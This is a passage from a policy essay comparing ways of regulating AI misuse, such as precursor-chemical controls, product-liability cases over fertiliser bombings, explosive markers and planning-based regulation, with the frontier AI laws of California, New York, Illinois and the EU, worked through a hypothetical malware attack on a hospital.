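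Two details of the regulation would matter if legislators copied it for AI. It covers any supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", whereas suppliers can escape liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive by giving the product away. Online marketplaces are also not liable under the regulation for suspicious sales they miss, provided they had reasonable procedures for detecting them.

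It is hard to tell how many attacks the regulation has prevented, because bombings are rare and a bomber may need to buy only once. Member states must report each year how many suspicious transactions, thefts and inspections they recorded, but a rise in suspicious transactions could mean that there are more bombers or that shopkeepers are more alert. Methamphetamine producers buy precursors constantly and have many customers, so the effects of cutting off their supply are much easier to measure.

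### Closing two suppliers in 1995

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared records from before and after the shutdown, including the prices and purity of drugs undercover agents bought, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, and reported crimes.

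| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

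Some other change is unlikely to explain the before-and-after difference, because several independent sets of records show sharp changes at the same time, followed by reversals. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Even so, the DEA probably kept thousands of people out of hospital in the meantime by acting against two companies rather than thousands of drug makers.

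The finding on crime is less certain than the others. A later thesis, *Precursor to crime*, points out that Dobkin and Nicosia used data from California alone. They found that the number of people going to hospital because of the drug halved, while burglary and violence hardly changed. If they are right, hospital visits were a poor guide to crime, and the number of accounts an AI company closes may likewise be a poor guide to how many hospitals are attacked.

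Dobkin and Nicosia thought the controls might be the DEA's greatest success against a major illegal drug. In a passage Shostack quotes in *It’s hard to change a market*, they attributed this success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that such controls would work as well for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

### Restrictions at the pharmacy

The pharmacy rules targeted people who made small amounts of methamphetamine at home. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule in Mississippi, which in 2010 began requiring a doctor's prescription for the cold medicines that were sold over the counter in other states. They compared Mississippi with a "synthetic" counterpart, an average of other states weighted to resemble Mississippi before the law changed.

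Cunningham and colleagues concluded that prescription laws can reduce the number of small labs. But they found no evidence that the law affected the price of methamphetamine, which should have risen if the drug had become scarcer. They did not expect the law to change drug use much, because production could move to another state. The milder limits on over-the-counter sales also reduced the number of labs, by about a third, with no detectable change in consumption or drug arrests.

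Fewer labs mean fewer fires and less toxic waste in people's homes, so the laws did some good even if drug use did not fall. Similarly, an AI developer could add a safeguard and truthfully report that far fewer criminals were using its model, even though hospitals suffered as many attacks as before.

### Supply from somewhere else

The restrictions did not keep methamphetamine scarce in the long term. According to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, use and lab incidents declined for a few years after states began limiting precursor sales in 2004 and federal limits followed in 2006. The share of Americans aged 12 and over who had used the drug in the past year then rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018.

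By then Mexico had become the main supplier. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports DEA figures showing that production in the United States fell by 56% from 2010 to 2015. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. These national trends show that American pharmacies had stopped being an important bottleneck, but not how much of the shift the restrictions caused, since Mexican producers might have expanded anyway.

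Producers also switch to what officials call "designer precursors", unlisted substitutes that do the same job as a listed chemical. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), assessed nine more precursors in 2025, and EU-wide controls on them took effect on 18 September 2026. In November two committees of the European Parliament voted 85 to four for a broader law, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The law would restrict designer precursors and require online marketplaces to check that sellers are authorised before their listings appear.

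A list of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness as a list of controlled precursors, because people can switch to substitutes that aren't on it. Regulators would also have less time to update the list. Replacing a precursor requires a chemist to find a substitute and somebody to manufacture it, while an attacker who loses access to one model can try another the same afternoon.

### Why the fertiliser makers were not liable

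While regulators were restricting precursors, victims of two bombings tried to make the manufacturers pay. Police caught bombers in both cases, but they could not have paid for more than a tiny part of the damage. The victims also claimed that the manufacturers could have sold a safer product, and the hospital would make the same claim about the developer of an AI model without safeguards.

The Oklahoma City bomb of April 1995 killed 168 people. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), victims sued the company that they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. They argued that it had sold an explosive grade mislabelled as farm fertiliser. They also argued that, even if the product was the ordinary grade, the company should have mixed in additives already known to the industry or not sold it as fertiliser at all.

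Chief Judge David Russell dismissed the case without a trial. He assumed the victims' factual claims were true, including that a speaker at an industry symposium in the early 1970s had asked to what extent malicious people could make big explosions with ordinary fertiliser. ICI employees had chaired and moderated that symposium. Russell accepted that the company could have foreseen terrorist use in a general way, and that the fertiliser may have made the bombing easier. But the bombers had bought it under an alias from a farm co-operative whose customers were typically farmers. He held that this particular crime was not reasonably foreseeable and that the bombers alone were its legal cause. His reasoning applied to the fertiliser "in whatever form", so a safer formula would not have changed the result.

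The federal appeals court agreed in 1998. According to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, it also held that the fertiliser was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer. Under that test, courts consider the danger to the farmer who spreads the fertiliser, but not to the people who work next to a truck bomb. A hospital harmed by the misuse of an AI model it had never used would face the same difficulty.

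The claim about a safer formula was more detailed in the suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, said that in 1968 an inventor had patented a way to make one of the fertilisers impossible to detonate. It said the process added little to the cost and that any manufacturer could have used it without paying a royalty since 1985. It also said that several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, and that American states had considered requiring additives but the industry had resisted.

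In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), Judge Jane Roth of the Third Circuit took all this as true and still ruled for the manufacturers. She held that they had no duty to stop buyers from turning a raw material that is not dangerous in itself into something dangerous, or to prevent criminal misuse entirely foreign to the product's purpose. Under New Jersey law, one accident 50 years earlier, one American bombing and scattered attacks abroad did not make this bombing foreseeable enough.

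New York law helped the Port Authority even less, because foreseeability would not have been enough. Roth cited a case in which someone had put cyanide into Tylenol capsules. The victim's side argued that solid tablets would have been harder to poison, and a similar poisoning had happened four years before. The court found no duty to design a product to "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering". In another New York case, the maker of a machine was not liable after its owner altered the safety guard, no matter how foreseeable the alteration was. The developer of an open-weight model could rely on that case if the hospital's attacker had removed the model's refusals.

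The Port Authority also complained that the manufacturers had not told their distributors to check that buyers had a lawful purpose. The court found no such duty, and thought that such determined terrorists would have got past the check anyway. EU Regulation 2019/1148 now requires roughly what the Port Authority wanted, and a seller that skips the check breaks the law even if no one builds a bomb.

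Both courts dismissed the claims at the outset, so neither had to decide whether the additives worked. A US National Research Council committee reported in 1998 that nobody had found a practical additive that reliably prevented detonation, so the victims might have lost on the facts at trial. AI developers would probably find it easier to argue that no practical safeguard exists for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which already have filters and account checks.

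Judge William Hoeveler agreed with Roth but warned that the decision rested largely on the crime having been unforeseeable, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He thought experience and a failure to use available safeguards might eventually create new duties for manufacturers. AI developers could hardly call malware unforeseeable in 2026, when they publish reports about it themselves. The raw-material argument is also weaker if a model wrote the finished malware than if it supplied a few routine functions. But even if the hospital won on both points, it could still lose the case in a state that follows New York's rule.

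Roth left any wider duty to the legislature, which moved slowly. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of the type of fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not completed it by 2023.

### Marking explosives

Manufacturers can add two kinds of marker to an explosive. A detection marker helps a machine or a dog find the explosive before it goes off. An identification marker, or taggant, is meant to survive the blast so that investigators can work out who made the explosive and who bought it.

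In 1988, a bomb hidden in luggage destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In response, governments signed a convention in Montreal in 1991 that requires countries to ban the manufacture of plastic explosives unless they contain a chemical marker that detectors can pick up. The marker helps security staff find a bomb even if nobody knows who the bomber is. It does not help against homemade explosives, and the convention gave governments years to use up or destroy their unmarked stocks.

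Taggants have a more mixed record. In the 1970s an American company developed microscopic plastic particles with coloured layers that formed a code. During a government trial, particles from a 1979 truck bombing in Maryland helped investigators trace the explosive to a dealer, whose records led them to the killer. Switzerland has required taggants since 1980. The United States has never required them, because explosives manufacturers feared the particles made their products less stable and the gun lobby opposed putting them in gunpowder. In 1998 the National Research Council committee thought the case for a general requirement was still unproven.

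The Maryland taggant was useful because the dealer had kept a record of who bought that batch. Without a similar record of downloads, a mark in an open-weight model would let the hospital sue the developer but would not help the police find the attacker. An AI equivalent of the detection marker would be a pattern that the hospital's security software could recognise as the malware arrived. An attacker who can edit the code can probably remove such a pattern much more easily than a bomber can remove the marker from a plastic explosive.

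### A security programme that lapsed

Criminals can also steal precursors. From 2007 the US government ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the programme's history in *Chemical Security* (September 2026). By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities out of about 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Inspectors found problems such as unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. The government could order facilities to fix these problems before anyone exploited them.

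The law that authorised the programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Much of the chemical industry wanted the programme back. 3E, a provider of information on chemical regulation, reports that a member of Congress later proposed an amendment about the programme to the annual defence bill.

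CFATS was still lapsed when GAO reported. Facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need, and the agency that ran it can no longer inspect them, make them fix weaknesses or require them to report which chemicals they hold. The agency offers voluntary help instead, but the staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it has stopped most of its on-site assessments.

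Companies told GAO they most missed being able to check employees against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. The programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, at a cost of about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each person found. Nobody knows what those 13 people would have done, so it is unclear whether the programme was good value. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation.

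Nobody has measured whether the lapse made chemicals easier to steal. The agency has not assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer reliable enough to analyse. The lapse also shows a weakness of regulation that the economic comparison with liability leaves out. Inspections stop when the legal authority for them expires or the staff leave, even if almost everyone in the House and much of the industry supports them. Negligence law does not depend on a vote to renew it, although it had done little for the bombing victims.

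### A chemical runs out and a downloaded model does not

Precursor controls work largely because producers use the chemicals up and have to buy more. Someone who makes methamphetamine every month has to get past the seller's checks every month. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching him, he gets through a year of 12 purchases with probability 0.9^12, or about 28%. Someone who downloads an AI model faces only one check, so a check of the same quality lets him through 90% of the time. He can then use the model for years and give copies to others, who face no check.

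The 1995 shutdown worked so quickly because production uses up precursor chemicals, so producers ran short without new supplies. By contrast, if a developer stopped distributing an open-weight model, everyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

The comparison with chemicals works best when the hospital's attacker uses a hosted model under a false name. If he needs three weeks of help with his code, he has to return to the host dozens of times, and each request is another chance to detect him. The host can also cut him off immediately, whereas a chemical supplier cannot take back what it has sold. The methamphetamine evidence suggests that losing access would stop him only temporarily. The whole methamphetamine market took between four and 18 months to recover, and a single attacker who can switch to another model would probably need much less time.

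The comparison also holds, though less well, for an attacker who uses a reseller. He still needs the host's computers for every request, and the reseller is in much the same position as the two companies that the DEA closed. Hosts and police could cause a serious shortage by cutting resellers off together if a handful supplied most criminals, but closing a few would achieve little if there are hundreds. A reseller can also replace a blocked account with a newly stolen key, which is easier than finding a new source of a controlled chemical in bulk.

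The comparison with precursor chemicals fails for the downloaded model once its weights are public. A control can still work before then, much as a regulator can restrict a new chemical before it goes on sale. Afterwards, the attacker may need other things that, unlike the weights, run out, such as rented computing power if the model is too large for his own machines. The model also becomes less useful to him as hospitals repair the weaknesses it can find, so he may eventually want a newer one. But if another developer has published a newer model's weights by then, he can download them without passing any check.

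## Regulating how developers manage risk

The chemical security programme that lapsed in 2023 was management-based regulation meant to prevent deliberate harm. Most other regulation of this kind deals with accidents, contamination or pollution.

### From hazard analysis to audit

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe planning rules for food safety, chemical accidents and toxic pollution. Food safety is the clearest example. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which could not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Under it, a plant must:

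1. list what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing, and how likely that is;
2. find the "critical control points", the stages at which it can remove or reduce a hazard;
3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature;
4. decide how, and how often, its staff will check that limit;
5. respond to a failed check by finding the cause, preventing a repeat and keeping the affected food off the market;
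6. keep records and evaluate whether the plan works.

The plant chooses its own limits and equipment. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples and watch the staff at work.

An AI host could treat account opening and each request for code as control points. Its limit might be the number of malware alerts an account can trigger before an employee reviews the account. If an account exceeded the limit, the host would close it and find out how the user had passed the identity check.

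### When planning rules suit the problem

Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based regulation is strongest when firms differ widely and results are hard to measure. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can find one good method and require everyone to use it. If results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a standard for them and let firms choose the method.

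Some AI developers sell access to a hosted model directly, some sell it through resellers, and others publish the model's weights, so no single safeguard would work for all of them.

The results of a developer's risk management would be hard to measure even if police caught every attacker, because the most serious attacks are rare and have several causes. When the attacker cannot be traced, the regulator may not learn which model was used, or whether one was used at all, so it cannot rank developers by the harm their models do. An inspector can still find out from a host's plan and records alone that it promised to review suspicious accounts and didn't, and can do so before an attack happens.

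Design mandates, which require a fixed safeguard, share that advantage. The inability to trace misusers is therefore a reason to prefer either design mandates or planning requirements to rules that depend on measuring harm. Planning requirements are preferable to design mandates because developers differ so much.

### Requiring firms to follow their plans

Some laws require a firm only to write a plan. Massachusetts makes companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals look for ways to use less, but does not make them adopt the changes they find. In one study, about 80% of the facilities surveyed had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Such laws work when the firm benefits from the changes, for instance by wasting less material.

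In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of Cₚ, and then whether to carry out the plan, which is worth M to the firm. M is negative if carrying out the plan costs the firm more than it saves. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to use the expected value, E(M), when deciding whether to plan. The government can impose an expected penalty of P₁ on a firm that does not plan, and P₂ on a firm that plans but does not follow through.

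| Is planning worthwhile for the firm? | Is following the plan worthwhile? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > Cₚ | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < Cₚ | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > Cₚ | No: M < 0 | Following the plan |
| No: E(M) < Cₚ | No: M < 0 | Both |

They expect the last case to be the most common, and give food safety as an example. Investigators struggle to trace contaminated food to a particular plant, so the plant has too little reason to look for hazards or to fix them. A developer whose model is hard to trace is in much the same position.

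In the hospital example, for instance, when investigators identify the model one time in four, the $1.5 million safeguard saves the developer only $0.4 million a year, so M is −$1.1 million. Suppose the analysis that leads to the safeguard costs another $0.1 million. The developer will install the safeguard only if P₂ is above $1.1 million. It will do the analysis only if P₁ is above $1.2 million, because otherwise it is cheaper to have no plan and accept the penalty.

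A penalty for ignoring a plan can discourage planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change costing $2 million, which the regulator would force the firm to make, the expected value falls to −$100,000. Developers may avoid testing their models for a similar reason, as Ramakrishnan warned they might under liability. The law therefore has to penalise a developer that doesn't look for risks as well as one that finds them and does nothing.

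### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management-based regulation should be the main approach to AI. Guardrails work on a road whose course is known, but AI systems differ too much in design and purpose for regulators to predict how they will develop, and people keep finding new uses for the general-purpose ones. The paper's examples of harm include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media that showed a teenager material about suicide, and an experimental hiring program that favoured men. One fixed rule could hardly cover all three, and it might not prevent even the harm it was written for. For example, a ban on using racial data would not end discrimination if a model could infer race from postcodes.

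Coglianese and Crum compare this kind of regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person keeps hold of the other end. They would have firms document what their systems are for and how they might fail, test them, and keep watching for new problems after release. The tests could include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Firms with riskier systems or a bad record might face more frequent monitoring or need a regulator's approval for their plans.

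They concede that firms may "go through the motions", producing the required documents and changing little. Regulators or other outsiders would therefore have to audit the firms, with access to information about how each model was trained and operates. They also accept some fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as a requirement that chatbots direct people who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. A duty to keep logs could be another such rule.

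Their examples mostly concern systems that fail or cause harm in ordinary use, whereas the hospital's attacker wants the model to work well. The leash comparison also assumes that someone still controls the model. An open-weight developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights, so almost all its useful risk management happens before release.

### The record of planning rules

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. A related analysis that Bennear presented at a research conference, reported in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based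 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that plants under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere.

Her comparison makes it less likely that a nationwide trend explains the result. But the plants reported their own releases, and reported figures can change even when actual pollution doesn't. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring may raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

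An early improvement might also fade once plants have made the cheapest changes. Some of the conference participants expected the opposite, that the largest effects would come years later, when a company designs its next product or production process. If they are right, planning may work too slowly for an industry that releases new models every few months, although each release also gives a developer a chance to apply what it has learned.

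The food safety figures are encouraging but harder to interpret. After HACCP began, the share of meat samples containing Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are simple before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have caused part of the decline. They also report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but this is weak evidence for the federal rules on chemical accidents, because regulators did not adopt the first rule until 1992 or the second until 1996.

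Other programmes achieved less. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal scheme in which they improved their management and set environmental goals, but many of their improvements came before the scheme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies have effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent, and that they are too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection. Many participants doubted that planning alone would persuade firms to make large investments. This objection is serious for AI, where the most effective precaution may be to delay a valuable release.

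### From accidents to attacks

Even if a rule makes catastrophes less likely, the effect may not be detectable in the statistics. Suppose a planning rule cuts the yearly chance of the hospital attack from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of ten years without an attack would then rise from about 90% (0.99^10) to about 98% (0.998^10), so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the rule worked. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that a long period without a disaster can mislead regulators in this way, and suggests tracking near misses.

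A host could count the malware requests it blocks and the accounts it closes, but those counts are as ambiguous as shopkeepers' reports of suspicious sales. Testers who pose as attackers provide a better measure because they know how many attempts they made. The Department of Agriculture similarly tests meat for Salmonella instead of relying only on meat plants' paperwork.

Attackers, unlike bacteria in a food plant, can also deliberately work around a safety plan. A factory that removes nine of ten equally likely causes of an accident should have 90% fewer accidents. But closing nine of ten routes to a developer's model may hardly change the number of attacks, because a determined attacker can use the tenth. The percentages from food and chemicals therefore cannot predict how much planning would reduce crime. They are better evidence that a duty to plan can make managers look for problems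 they would otherwise have ignored, which could happen with crime as well as with accidents.

Another reason to require planning is that a developer with a duty to update its plan has to respond when attackers change their methods. Coglianese's *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* lists security breaches, plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns among the incidents regulators try to prevent. The closest precedent, the lapsed chemical security programme, left little usable data.

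### Plans that satisfy the auditor and change little

Food regulators soon found many inadequate plans. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants and found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had not completed their hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

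The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees seafood, had far fewer inspectors. It visited each processor once a year, and in about half the visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most seafood processors' plans still did not comply.

Contamination of meat fell during the same period, so incomplete plans may still do some good, though something else may have caused the decline. The 47 plants were also less than 1% of those the department inspected. The deeper problem is that even a plan that looks complete may omit hazards. Management-based regulation relies on what a firm knows about its own risks, and the firm can most easily leave out the hazards that only it can see.

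Independent auditors could supply expertise that a regulator lacks. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, and the regulator has to check their work as well as the developer's. The regulator could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself and billing the developer.

A regulator could also have the power to reject a plan. Canada approves seafood processors' plans in advance, while the FDA, which has fewer resources per plant, checks them afterwards. Advance approval should be more manageable for advanced AI because few companies develop the most capable models. It is also more valuable for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. The main danger is that an inexperienced regulator approves a weak plan, and the developer later cites the approval as proof that it was careful.

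Incident reports would show whether an approved plan was working. Coglianese and Crum point to a system that lets anyone anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots to the US aviation regulator, and suggest a central, mandatory system for AI. If one host reported a reseller it had cut off, other hosts could check whether the reseller had moved to them. Open-weight developers would have few incidents to report, so most information about their models would have to come from victims and security firms.

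Developers may hesitate to report incidents if the reports could be used against them in court. Governments faced a similar problem with companies' internal environmental audits, and tried to reassure companies by promising that they would generally not use the audits to penalise them. A similar promise to AI developers would not stop a victim, such as a hospital, from using the reports to sue. The law could prevent this by keeping the reports out of civil cases, but that would deprive victims of evidence they badly need.

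Employees may be the only people who know that a manager removed a risk from the plan or altered a test result. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who argued that, without protection for whistleblowers, firms had little reason not to falsify their records. Whistleblower protection works as well for an open-weight model as for a hosted one, because the misconduct happens inside the company before release. But it depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to risk a career to report it, and in a small team managers may easily guess who spoke.

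### What the hospital could expect from a plan

A rule on AI misuse could list the subjects that each developer must address and let the developer decide how to address them. If the law required only "appropriate" steps against misuse, an inspector would find it hard to prove a breach, and if it prescribed every step, it would become a set of design mandates. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown, but lets the plant decide what the instructions are.

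| Attacker's route | What the developer should settle in its plan | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Which abilities need a verified identity; how many alerts lead to a review, and how soon | Records of flagged accounts; test accounts under invented names |
| Reseller | What resellers must know about their customers; which patterns suggest an illicit reseller; when to cut one off | Contracts; alerts for each reseller; test purchases from illicit resellers |
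| Published weights | What the model can do after someone removes its refusals; which results would stop or delay release; who decides | Dated test results; records of the decision; the inspector's own tests before release |

Suppose the developer commits to reviewing accounts within 24 hours of their third malware alert. An inspector samples 200 such accounts and finds that staff reviewed 60 of them late or not at all. The developer has broken its own plan, whether or not any of the 60 users ever attacked anyone. But if the plan had allowed 300 alerts before a review, the developer could have complied fully while the hospital's attacker finished his malware. The inspector therefore also needs the power to challenge the number of alerts the plan allows.

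Limits on individual accounts would often miss an illicit reseller who spreads his customers across many stolen keys, so the developer's plan should also cover signs that connect accounts, such as identical requests from keys that belong to unrelated firms. An inspector could test the plan by buying access from an illicit reseller, much as undercover officers did in gun shops, and timing how long the developer took to cut off that access.

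For an open-weight model, the plan has to focus on the decision to publish. The developer's staff should remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test that copy, since an attacker is likely to use one like it. They should also compare it with models people can already download. The developer should write down beforehand which results would lead it to delay publication, so that an inspector can see whether managers relaxed the limit after the results came in.

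A developer could also do all of this properly, decide that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, and still supply the model used to shut down the hospital, without breaking any rule. Even if it had skipped its tests, the fine would go to the government, not the hospital.

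## Frontier AI laws already enacted

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use management-based regulation for the developers of the most capable AI models. A developer must write down how it handles severe risks, follow those procedures, and report certain incidents to a government body. None of the four laws makes a developer pay for a crime committed by someone who misuses its model.

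The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first frontier AI law in the United States. It is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025, and an amended version that closely follows California's law replaced it in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines.

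The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its main duties start a year later. The act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable general models. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply some other way.

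| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines a year later |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵; the Commission can add others |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue over $500m | Same | Same | Any provider of such a model in the EU |
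| What they must plan | A safety framework, reviewed yearly | Same | Same | How to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| What they must publish | The framework; a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the code, summaries where these help reduce risk |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Under the code, usually outside testing of models |
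| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office | Attorney General; the state emergency agency | European Commission |
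| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed safeguard | None | None | None | None, though security must be "adequate" |

The state laws require a large developer to write a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside testers and responds to incidents. The developer sets its own thresholds, but it must follow the framework. Massachusetts's planning law for toxic chemicals doesn't require companies to follow their plans.

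Developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish a short report on each new model and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that did not report an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine under those clauses.

New York's law is easier to update than California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and add reporting requirements. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

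Illinois's audit rules address some of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which mostly means checking whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

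Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because all generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU rules cover more developers, though, because their computing threshold is a tenth of the American one and they have no revenue test that would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

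### Whether the hospital attack would count

A state framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk", which all three states define in the same way. The developer's model must be at risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
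- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The framework clearly covers harm by third parties in the case of weapons, because the model is helping someone else. It is meant to address people such as an untraceable terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen.

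The hospital's attacker, by contrast, caused a $200 million loss, a fifth of the $1 billion threshold, and much of that may be lost income rather than property damage. Malware that spread to six such hospitals might pass the threshold if a court treated the spread as one incident. But if the attacker spent three weeks pasting broken code into the model and testing the results, he was supervising it, and the attack would fall outside the definition no matter how many hospitals closed.

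The supervision test oddly excludes an attack if the attacker checks every step, but may cover it if he leaves an AI agent to run unattended on the network. This may matter less in practice than it appears, because a developer has to assess the risk before it knows how closely any attacker will supervise the model. A host that prepares for unsupervised attacks will probably use filters and account reviews that also catch supervised ones. The California Legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among the malicious uses that concerned it, without mentioning supervision, but that passage explains the law's purpose and creates no duty.

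The states also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If the attacker could have found the same instructions on a website, the developer need not count the risk of its model repeating them. The developer must still count that risk if the only other source is a rival's model, which removes one way for small increases in danger to accumulate across models. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model breaks into a network by itself, even if a public manual explains how to do it.

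European law comes closer to covering an attack on a hospital. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale. The definition has no minimum number of deaths and no supervision test. The code lists cyberattacks among four kinds of risk that signatories must always assess. An attack on one hospital may be too small to count as a systemic risk, but a model that lets many people attack hospitals would be hard to leave out of the assessment.

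### Open weights, stolen weights and unseen incidents

All three states treat publishing a model's weights as deployment, because "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification. A large developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards as part of deciding whether to publish, and issue a report on the model no later than the release. The state laws don't require it to test a copy with the refusals removed or to delay publication if a test goes badly, but it must do both if it commits to them in its framework.

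The state laws impose almost no duties specific to open-weight models after publication. Someone who strips out a model's refusals and republishes it doesn't become a frontier developer, because they haven't used the required computing power themselves. If a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, ignored an American state's law, the state might find it as hard to collect the fine as the hospital would to collect damages from the attacker.

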